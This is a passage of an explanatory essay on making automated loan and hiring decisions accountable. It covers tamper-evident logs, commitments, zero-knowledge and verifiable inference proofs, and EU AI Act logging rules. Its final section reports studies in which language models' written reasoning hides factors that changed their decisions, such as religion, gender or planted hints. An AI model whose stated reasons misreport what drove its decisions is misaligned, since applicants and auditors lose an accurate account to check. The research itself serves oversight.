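To prevent this, the lender has to deposit the number 141 with someone it does not control, such as a regulator. That number protects all three records because it depends on all of them. The lender can still rewrite anything it logged after the last deposit, so a nightly deposit leaves up to a day of records unprotected.

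Digital signatures alone also don't stop the lender from rewriting its records. A signer makes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the lender signs each record, an intruder without the key cannot forge one, but the lender can sign a rewritten version. A dated signature from the regulator on the deposited fingerprint prevents the lender from back-dating that version. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which proposes a record-keeping system for agencies with secret rules, calls this protection "indelibility".

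None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the lending software falsely wrote "Refused because of irregular income" at 10:14:05, the chain preserves that sentence just as it preserves the score.

### Fixing a rule without revealing it

The lender could also lodge a fingerprint of its lending rule, but that might reveal the rule. If the file contained only "minimum score 640", a rival could fingerprint the same sentence with every score from 300 to 850 and see which one matched.

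A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a long random value into the calculation. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. Outsiders learn nothing about the contents, and the lender cannot swap them. To open the commitment, the lender hands over the rule and an opening key, and anyone can check that they match the commitment.

The lender might refuse to open its cryptographic commitment, or might have committed to gibberish. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. If a party deliberately loses electronic evidence, US federal courts may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Kroll and colleagues would rather detect a meaningless commitment at the start.

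### Proving the result

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues propose that the decision-maker publish commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome.

For step 5 of the invented loan, A would contain revision 18, B the ratio of 45% and the score of 612, and C the refusal. An outsider could confirm that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C, without seeing any of the three. If the proofs for all applicants refer to the same A, the lender used one rule for everyone. The applicant would also need the opening keys for B and C, to check that B contains the right data and C contains the refusal stated in the letter.

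Many of these systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, set out in general form. It lets someone check a long sum without adding it up. Take

$$h(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy$$

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the lender claims a total of 9.

1. The lender adds up over y only and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
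2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The lender sends h with x set to 5, which is 16y + 10. Putting in y = 0 and y = 1 gives 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, for which 16y + 10 is 58. The checker then confirms that h(5, 3) really is 58.

If the lender had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random x the false one almost certainly gives a wrong number. The lender then has to support that number with another false expression, and the final check exposes it. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous range, so a false total is extremely unlikely to pass.

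Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that every entry in a matrix product, the main operation in a neural network, is a sum of this kind. The protocol by itself leaks some intermediate values, so zero-knowledge systems hide them with random masks.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues use the example of the US diversity visa lottery, in which the State Department offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. Software puts the applicants from each region in random order, and the department takes a set number from the top of each list. For the 2012 lottery, the department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect favouritism, and winners risk reprisals from people who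 think the US government rewarded them for secret help.

Publishing the program would not settle these doubts. It took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Publishing the applications would expose the applicants. The redesigned lottery would work like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software.
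2. It publishes a commitment to all the applications.
3. A public ceremony produces a random starting number, called a seed. The software calculates all its random choices from the seed, so anyone who repeats the run gets the same order.
4. The department announces the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software produced them from the committed applications.
5. An oversight body opens the first commitment and checks that the software follows the statute.

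The department must not control the seed. If it did, it could run the lottery thousands of times in private and announce the draw it liked best.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the department could still add invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it chose. The proof would remain valid, because the software would have drawn correctly from the list it received. They suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting to prevent this fraud, but do not work out the details.

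*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent, without alerting the target.

### Proofs for machine-learning models

A learned model is also a calculation, so its owner can commit to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and prove an output in the same way. This matters to anyone who uses a model on someone else's computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

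Until recently, cryptographic proofs for large language models looked too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. (A token is a word or part of one, and parameters are mostly the model's weights.) That estimate assumed a separate 803-second proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once.

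In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues built an early system for language models. Sanjaya and colleagues timed that system on a 192-core machine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed another system, zkLLM. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system that runs on a single graphics processor and also gives figures for Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model parameters | What it proved | Proving time |
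|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | 64 tokens | 148 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion used per token | Batches of 24 passages, 1,024 tokens each | About 111 tokens per second |

The systems in the table use different hardware and offer different security guarantees, so the table does not rank them. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. Checking took 2.36 seconds for the zkLLM proof and 19 seconds on one processor core for the Sable proof.

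Proving is still far slower than running the model. zkGPT's proof took about 1,560 times as long as generating the 64 tokens, and Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which a bank could easily afford for a loan decision. A credit model with three inputs is also far smaller than any of these models, so I don't expect cost to be the main obstacle there.

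Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default its proof covers only one token. The proof also does not check the random sampling that many chatbots use to choose words, or show whether someone cut a reply short. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs.

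The model a company normally runs also differs from the version whose output it can prove. Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds, while these proofs work on whole numbers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main multiplications in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model, for one token, would take 34 hours in floating-point arithmetic and 95 seconds in whole numbers. Providers therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. Solberg's converted 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. If a company used the original for a decision and proved the output of the converted copy, the proof would be valid but would concern a different computation.

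### Running the decision again

An auditor who has model 4.2 and the three credit-file figures can run the model again and see whether it returns 612. This takes little more computation than the original decision. The auditor can also change the inputs to see what affects the score, which a proof of one result does not allow. But the auditor has to see the model and the applicant's data, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

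The rerun fails if the log lacks something that affected the decision. The credit file may have changed since then, the software may have used random numbers without storing a seed, or the model may update itself after every decision. Kroll and colleagues warn about this last case.

Rerunning a decision to check it can fail even if the lender kept everything. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in different orders, so an honest rerun on other hardware may not match exactly, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. For a credit score this matters only very close to a threshold, but in a language model one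 different token can change all the text after it.

One remedy is to fix the order of the arithmetic. *EigenAI* (2026) does this because its checkers compare outputs bit by bit, and a stray difference would make an honest operator look dishonest. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, then replays the computation in a fixed order before releasing the text. Exact replay also works for training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and added roughly 9 to 13% to the time per step.

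The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user and demands proofs of how far the replies depart from the claimed model. Over many requests, the auditor can distinguish rounding from cheating. This could expose a lender that routinely used a cheaper model, but it could not establish whether a particular refusal came from the claimed model.

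### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows which computation ran, but not that the inputs were true. The lender could give a valid proof of a refusal based on the phone company's mistaken report of a late payment. A proof about a score also does not show that anyone used the score, which was in doubt in the Austrian case.

The rule can also be unfair. A lender could commit to a discriminatory rule and prove that it applied the rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues state that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy, and they suggest proving extra properties, such as that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed the score. But a hiring model that penalises short job tenure could pass this test and still disadvantage women who left jobs to have children. Kim (2017), replying to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that the causes of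 bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical constraints cannot remove them. Proofs of training do not solve this problem, because they can show that a lender trained its model on the data it committed to, but not that those data represented the people who now apply.

A proof can support some explanations. For step 5, the lender could prove that the committed rule contains the thresholds its letter cites, but it could not prove this for the false letter about a general minimum of 640. For step 4, a proof that model 4.2 produced the score of 612 would not explain the score.

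## The logging duty in the EU AI Act

A lender can commit to its log, or prove something about a decision in it, only if its software keeps one. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require logs from systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products with AI built in, such as medical devices. The rest are uses listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, credit scoring and biometric identification, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on Annex III systems. Neither provision refers to the other, so a company could meet the logging duty and still lack the records it needs for an explanation.

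### Three purposes for a log

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log has to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may make the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may lead to a substantial modification of it;
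- monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market;
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use.

A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Both definitions appear in *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the article. In the invented loan example, if a software company supplied model 4.2, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer, but if the lender built the model itself, it is both.

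The Act's three purposes for logging do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each model output so that engineers can find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and notice when the data or the results drift over time. A log can do both well without showing why a particular applicant was refused.

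Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face from camera footage. The log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Someone the police stopped after a false match could learn a lot from these entries, though the list does not include how close the match was. Article 12 does not name any fields for credit scoring. The UN rules for driverless vehicles are more specific, since they name events that the recorder must store.

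### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

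The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the applicant who was automatically refused in the loan example would rely on the GDPR, as CK did. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion piece before the EU adopted the Act that questioned how much Article 86 adds. Article 86 is probably most useful when a person makes the decision. If a loan officer reads the score of 612, weighs it against other evidence and refuses the loan, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, but the officer has still based the decision partly on the model's output.

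### The refused loan under both articles

The table takes facts that a full explanation of the refusal might include and compares them with what Article 12 requires.

| Fact | In the loan log | Under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a score of 612 | Step 4 | Not named, but monitoring the model would be hard without it |
| The three credit-file figures the model used | Step 4 | Not named; the provider could log only unusual values |
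| The debt ratio was 45% | Step 3 | Possibly outside the AI system |
| Revision 18 required a score of 640 | Step 5 | Possibly outside the AI system |
| How much each figure lowered the score | Missing | Not named |
| Whether an employee reviewed the case | Missing | Named only for biometric identification |

The duty may not cover steps 3 and 5 because it applies to an "AI system", which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Model 4.2 fits this definition, but the ratio calculator only divides one number by another, and the lending rule compares a score with a threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, added a list of technologies in July that includes expert systems, so handwritten rules can count as AI under the Act. The list does not settle whether two thresholds are enough to qualify. If the provider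 sells the model, the calculator and the rule as one product, the log should cover all three. If the lender bought only the model and wrote the rule itself, the log may stop at the score.

Suppose the provider's log records the time, the model version, the score, and a warning if an input falls outside the range of the training data. This arguably satisfies Article 12, because both companies can use it to watch for faults and drift. A month after the refusal, the lender could see from the log that model 4.2 gave someone a score of 612 at 10:14:05. Another applicant with the same score and a debt ratio of 38% would have got the loan, but the lender could not use this log to distinguish the two.

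The lender still owes an explanation, which gives it a reason to log more than Article 12 requires. But Article 86 doesn't require the explanation to come from a record made at the time. A lender without step 5 in its log could apply its current rule to the old score and write a convincing letter that would be wrong if revision 19 had changed the threshold in the meantime.

A letter saying that the debt ratio required a score of 640 and the model gave 612 would probably satisfy the wording of Article 86. But BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that "meaningful" should have the sense the CJEU gave it in CK's case. An explanation would then include the system's purpose, the specific personal data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome. BEUC also wants people to be able to tell from the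 explanation whether the company broke the Act, for instance by using biased data or failing to supervise the system.

The first demand is well supported, since the two laws share the word and much of their purpose. The second goes well beyond the text of Article 86. To meet it, the lender would need the records of model building that Cobbe and colleagues recommend, because no log of a single loan could be enough. BEUC asks the EU for guidelines and warns that without them the right may become "a purely formal obligation".

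### The draft standards

Two standards are meant to help providers decide what to log. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that covers logging among other subjects. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical detail and the European one relates it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while EN 18229-1 had only reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

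The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main test for choosing events. The provider has to consider risk when it decides which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry by where they come from:

- normal operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes;
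- automated monitoring, such as signs of bias, drift or an attack;
- human oversight, such as an employee's intervention.

The refused loan involved no error, attack or unusual input. The trigger for request outcomes could capture it, but only if the provider regards a wrongful refusal as a risk worth tracing. A provider concerned mostly with breakdowns could log breakdowns in detail and keep only a sample of ordinary decisions.

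*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that the draft standard EN 18229-1 separates changes within the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes around it, such as new users. The draft also covers the events that deployers need for monitoring and what providers must write about logging in the instructions for use.

Under the ISO draft, a log entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. These fields cover most of a step record, but not the version number or the links to earlier steps. The draft requires a way to trace connections between entries only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Without the link between steps 4 and 5, a reader would have to infer from the timestamps that the score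 of 612 led to this refusal, and could get this wrong if the lender handles several applications a second.

The draft's information model, set out in an annex, is a sample data structure that companies can adapt. The contents that VDE lists as required mostly concern faults: error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. An engineer needs all of these to diagnose a crash, but few would help a refused applicant. An entry may also include an annotation that gives context, which is the closest the draft comes to a stated reason. The annotation is optional, like the reason field in the robot recorder.

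Under the draft, each organisation must identify its own requirements for keeping logs intact and confidential. It must also consider that developers, testers and service providers need the logs for different purposes. VDE reports that outsiders can have access if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

The draft leaves the provider a lot of freedom but requires it to document its choices. In the technical documentation, the provider has to justify its criteria for selecting events and any limits it set for privacy or storage reasons, and specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. An authority could then challenge a decision to leave out ordinary refusals. According to the draft's introduction, nobody fully knows what is worth logging until the system is running, so some of these choices will turn out to be wrong.

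### Six months of personal data

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data-protection law, can change them. Regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires.

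The phrase "under their control" matters to a lender that rents its model. If the provider runs model 4.2 on its own servers, the lender may receive only the score. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often lasts longer than the contract for it, so a deployer that relies entirely on its supplier's log takes a risk.

The loan log also contains the applicant's income, debts and late payments. The GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force, allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need them. Since the purposes in Article 12 concern risk and monitoring, a cautious privacy officer might keep the scores and error messages but delete details such as each person's debts, which are needed to explain a decision.

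The best reply is that explaining decisions is also a legal duty, so the lender can name it as a purpose and keep the fields it requires. That purpose justifies keeping five short step records much more easily than a copy of the whole credit file. The lender can also replace the applicant's name with a case number and separately store the key that links them. Staff who monitor the model would see case numbers instead of names, while the person answering a complaint could still find the right record. Removing the link permanently would protect privacy better, but the lender could no longer explain the refusal to the applicant.

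Six months is also short compared with how long disputes take. An applicant refused in January who discovers the phone company's mistake in September may find that the lender deleted the log in July. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. The Austrian whose score a mail-order company looked up in April 2019 was still waiting for a final answer in June 2026. The EU's AI Office, which enforces part of the Act, has five years to impose a fine, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. It can order a company to preserve data, but it mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems on very large online platforms, so a national authority would normally supervise model 4.2.

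Defenders of the rule can reasonably answer that six months is a minimum and that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should be longer for credit. But a lender that wants to delete awkward evidence can cite data protection as a respectable reason. A better policy would be to keep the step records of each refusal until the time for challenging it has passed, and to freeze them as soon as a complaint arrives. An auditor looking for discrimination would also need records of approved loans, though the names could be removed from these.

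### Who would read the logs

A company can keep every required log for six months and then delete them all without anyone having read any of them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar problem with human oversight, where companies offer an organisation chart as proof. IAPP would instead expect a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

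Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. Regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial-services law. Monitoring also tends to reveal trends and can miss individual errors. For example, a chart of average scores would not show that one applicant typed 1,350 for debt payments instead of 1,050.

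The applicant would notice that mistake immediately if the lender's letter mentioned the ratio of 45%. Requests for explanations may therefore be the most reliable way to get someone to open an individual record. People must know that a high-risk system was involved before they can ask, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell them. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. A person who suspected a breach could then take the explanation to the authority that supervises the system and file a complaint.

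### When the duties begin

The logging duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays to the standards and to the appointment of national authorities. Machinery, which includes many industrial robots, will get its own requirements under separate legislation by 2 August 2028.

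Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore seems to have begun sixteen months before the duty to keep logs.

For now, though, the right may be worth little. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The Act also exempts operators of systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 as well. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

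The exemption applies to a type of system, not just to individual copies. If the provider sold its first copy of model 4.2 before December 2027 and never changed the design significantly, a lender could buy another copy without a logging function in 2029. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant change. Lenders regularly retrain credit models as borrowers and economic conditions change, so the answer will largely determine how soon the logging duty applies to them.

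## Language models that write their own reasons for loan and hiring decisions

Model 4.2 will return only a score, however often the lender retrains it. A large language model given the same application would write several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer. This chain of thought looks like a decision log that nobody had to design. It goes through the application step by step, quotes the applicant's figures, weighs them and ends with a decision. The lender can store it with a timestamp.

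The text is also worth taking seriously because reasoning written before a decision can affect it, unlike a comment added afterwards. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. When the model writes "approve" or "reject", its input therefore includes the reasoning it has already written. That input also includes the whole application, so a fact on the form can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

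### One sentence about religion

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. Each application had two versions that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often.

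In one published pair, Claude rejected one version of an application and approved the other. Both reasoning texts discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which Claude treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither text cited religion. An auditor who had only one of them would find a sensible argument based on real figures and no reason to look further. Across all the applications where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4%.

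The researchers used McNemar's test to check that the difference was not chance. It ignores every application that got the same decision twice and compares the two kinds of flip. Call *b* the number approved only with the minority religion and *c* the number approved only with the majority religion. A gap of 3.7 points in 2,500 applications means that *b* exceeds *c* by about 93. Together with the reported p-value, this implies roughly 224 flips one way and 131 the other:

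$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(224-131)^2}{224+131} \approx 24$$

If religion made no difference, a value this high would turn up about once in a million tests.

The test shows much less about any one applicant. Some 131 decisions went against the trend, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so some of the flips may be random. To find out whether religion decided one person's case, the lender would have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

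### Searching for unmentioned factors

Nobody told the software to test religion. It searches for influential factors in five steps:

1. It groups the applications by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which suggests factors that might affect a decision.
2. For each factor, a language model writes one version of an application with the factor and one without. Another check discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
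3. The software drops any factor that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of ordinary cases.
4. It runs the tested model on both versions and drops a factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions.
5. It applies McNemar's test, with a stricter standard the more factors it tests. With 50 factors, each needs a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

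A factor therefore counts as "unmentioned" if it is mentioned in at most 30% of the flipped cases. The exact threshold matters less than one might expect, because models tend to cite a given factor either most of the time or hardly at all. The counting method also favors the models, because a text that dismisses religion as "not a factor" counts as citing it, even if the dismissal is false.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. All date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

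| Task | Inputs | Unmentioned factors (number of models) | Size of effects, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Gender (5), names associated with Black people (5), Spanish (1) | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | Gender (5), command of English (3), formal tone (2), ethnicity (2), religion (1) | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | Race or ethnicity (4), gender (3) | 2.6 to 6.0 |

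Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair. They warn that the edits may change more than intended. The applicant in the published pair was named Miguel Garcia and had a Hindu affiliation, an unusual combination that may itself have affected the model. About a third of the detected effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so the overall pattern is better supported than some of the individual effects.

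An effect of a few percentage points will seldom change the outcome of a strong or hopeless application. But with a 3.7-point effect, a lender that handled 100,000 applications a year would decide thousands of them differently, and the stored reasoning would rarely show why.

The models stated many of the factors that influenced their decisions. In the hiring task, for example, they discussed how near a candidate lived and any international experience. In the loan task, the search dropped 97% of the potential factors for QwQ-32B because its reasoning cited them. Grok's reasoning was the most explicit about demographics, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok cited an applicant's background as a reason to admit them.

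To test the search itself, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain factors, sometimes openly and sometimes without mentioning them in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The language model that judged whether a text cited a factor agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples.

### From planted hints to real applications

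Earlier researchers had mostly introduced an influence themselves and then checked whether it appeared in the reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the reasoning, which supported whichever answer the model had picked.

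In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length. They gave the models hints, such as a suggested answer, and counted how often the models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate a complete account.

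Two other studies from 2025 examined hiring decisions. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. Karvonen and Marks found gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points on the same CVs that Arcuschin and colleagues later used. These effects were smaller when the model reasoned before answering, so written reasoning can improve decisions even if it is incomplete.

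*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

Which text a company keeps also matters. Many reasoning models produce a long working text followed by a shorter answer for the user. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a lender that stored only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgments.

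### When the reason is in the text

All these tests check whether an influence appears in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the reasoning text and checked whether the answer changed. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which Einstein normally appears more than 99% of the time, and added a sentence to the model's reasoning telling it to leave him out. The sentence gave either a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, or a mild one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

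| Model | Reason planted | Lists that still named the expected item | Replies that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences clearly changed the answers, so reasoning text can affect what a model answers. But when asked for their reasons, the models mostly gave unrelated ones, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be somewhat low, because the researchers apparently asked the question after every planted run, even when the item was still on the list.

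For a lender, this is a strong argument for storing the reasoning when the model writes it. The original text would contain the planted sentence, while an explanation requested a month later would probably omit it. (The same problem affects AI agents that report on tasks they have finished.)

### How to count a mention

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose the prompt says that a professor favours answer B, and the model writes, "The professor suggests B. Checking each option, B fits best." The text mentions the suggestion but presents the check as the reason. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

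| Detector | All cases | Hints that invite deference to a person | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Text patterns, then a vote by three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

The two detectors that use language models disagreed on 885 cases in which the hint invited deference. In 883 of them, the voting method accepted the text and Claude rejected it, which suggests that the detectors were measuring different things and not just making random errors. The choice of detector also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the voting method and seventh under Claude.

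The range of 39.7% to 89.9% in *Lie to Me* comes from the Claude detector. Chen and colleagues' figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 came from a different prompt and version of the model, so the difference between it and 74.8% does not show that the model improved. A company that claims its system states its reasons 90% of the time should therefore publish the test along with the number. The finding about religion is less affected by this problem, because the change in approvals is a count of decisions and only the 12.4% figure relies on a detector.

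### The argument against relying on the text

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an output unless something else confirms it. They set four conditions for it to be faithful:

- Causal relevance: each step matters, so replacing a step with its opposite should change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other source.
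- Completeness: the text discloses every factor that was critical to the conclusion.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the proper standards for the task, such as logic or law.

Claude's loan reasoning clearly fails on completeness. It may still pass on relevance, since the debt ratio probably did affect the decisions. The paper calls the four conditions jointly necessary but also says that soundness is not strictly required, because a model may itself reason badly. Not requiring soundness makes more sense for a decision log, because an auditor who suspects bad lending decisions needs an accurate record of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad.

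They trace the gap to how language models compute. A model processes information along many paths at once, but text can describe only one step at a time. In one experiment they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the sum with memorised patterns. When asked how, it described carrying digits, as schoolchildren learn to do. Models also often have several ways to reach the same answer. When researchers deleted the correct step "144 = 12 × 12" from a text about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, so it did not need that step.

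Many researchers overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it does. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

A lender might reply that human loan officers rationalise too. Barez and colleagues answer that people's accounts in important matters can be checked against documents and other evidence, while chains of thought often go unchecked. They add that training can lead a model to pursue aims that never appear in its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that nobody may inspect a person's mind. This is a persuasive case for checking models, but it gives human decision-makers too much credit, since the simulated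 loan officer in the earlier provenance example left even less of an account than Claude did.

### Omission and falsehood

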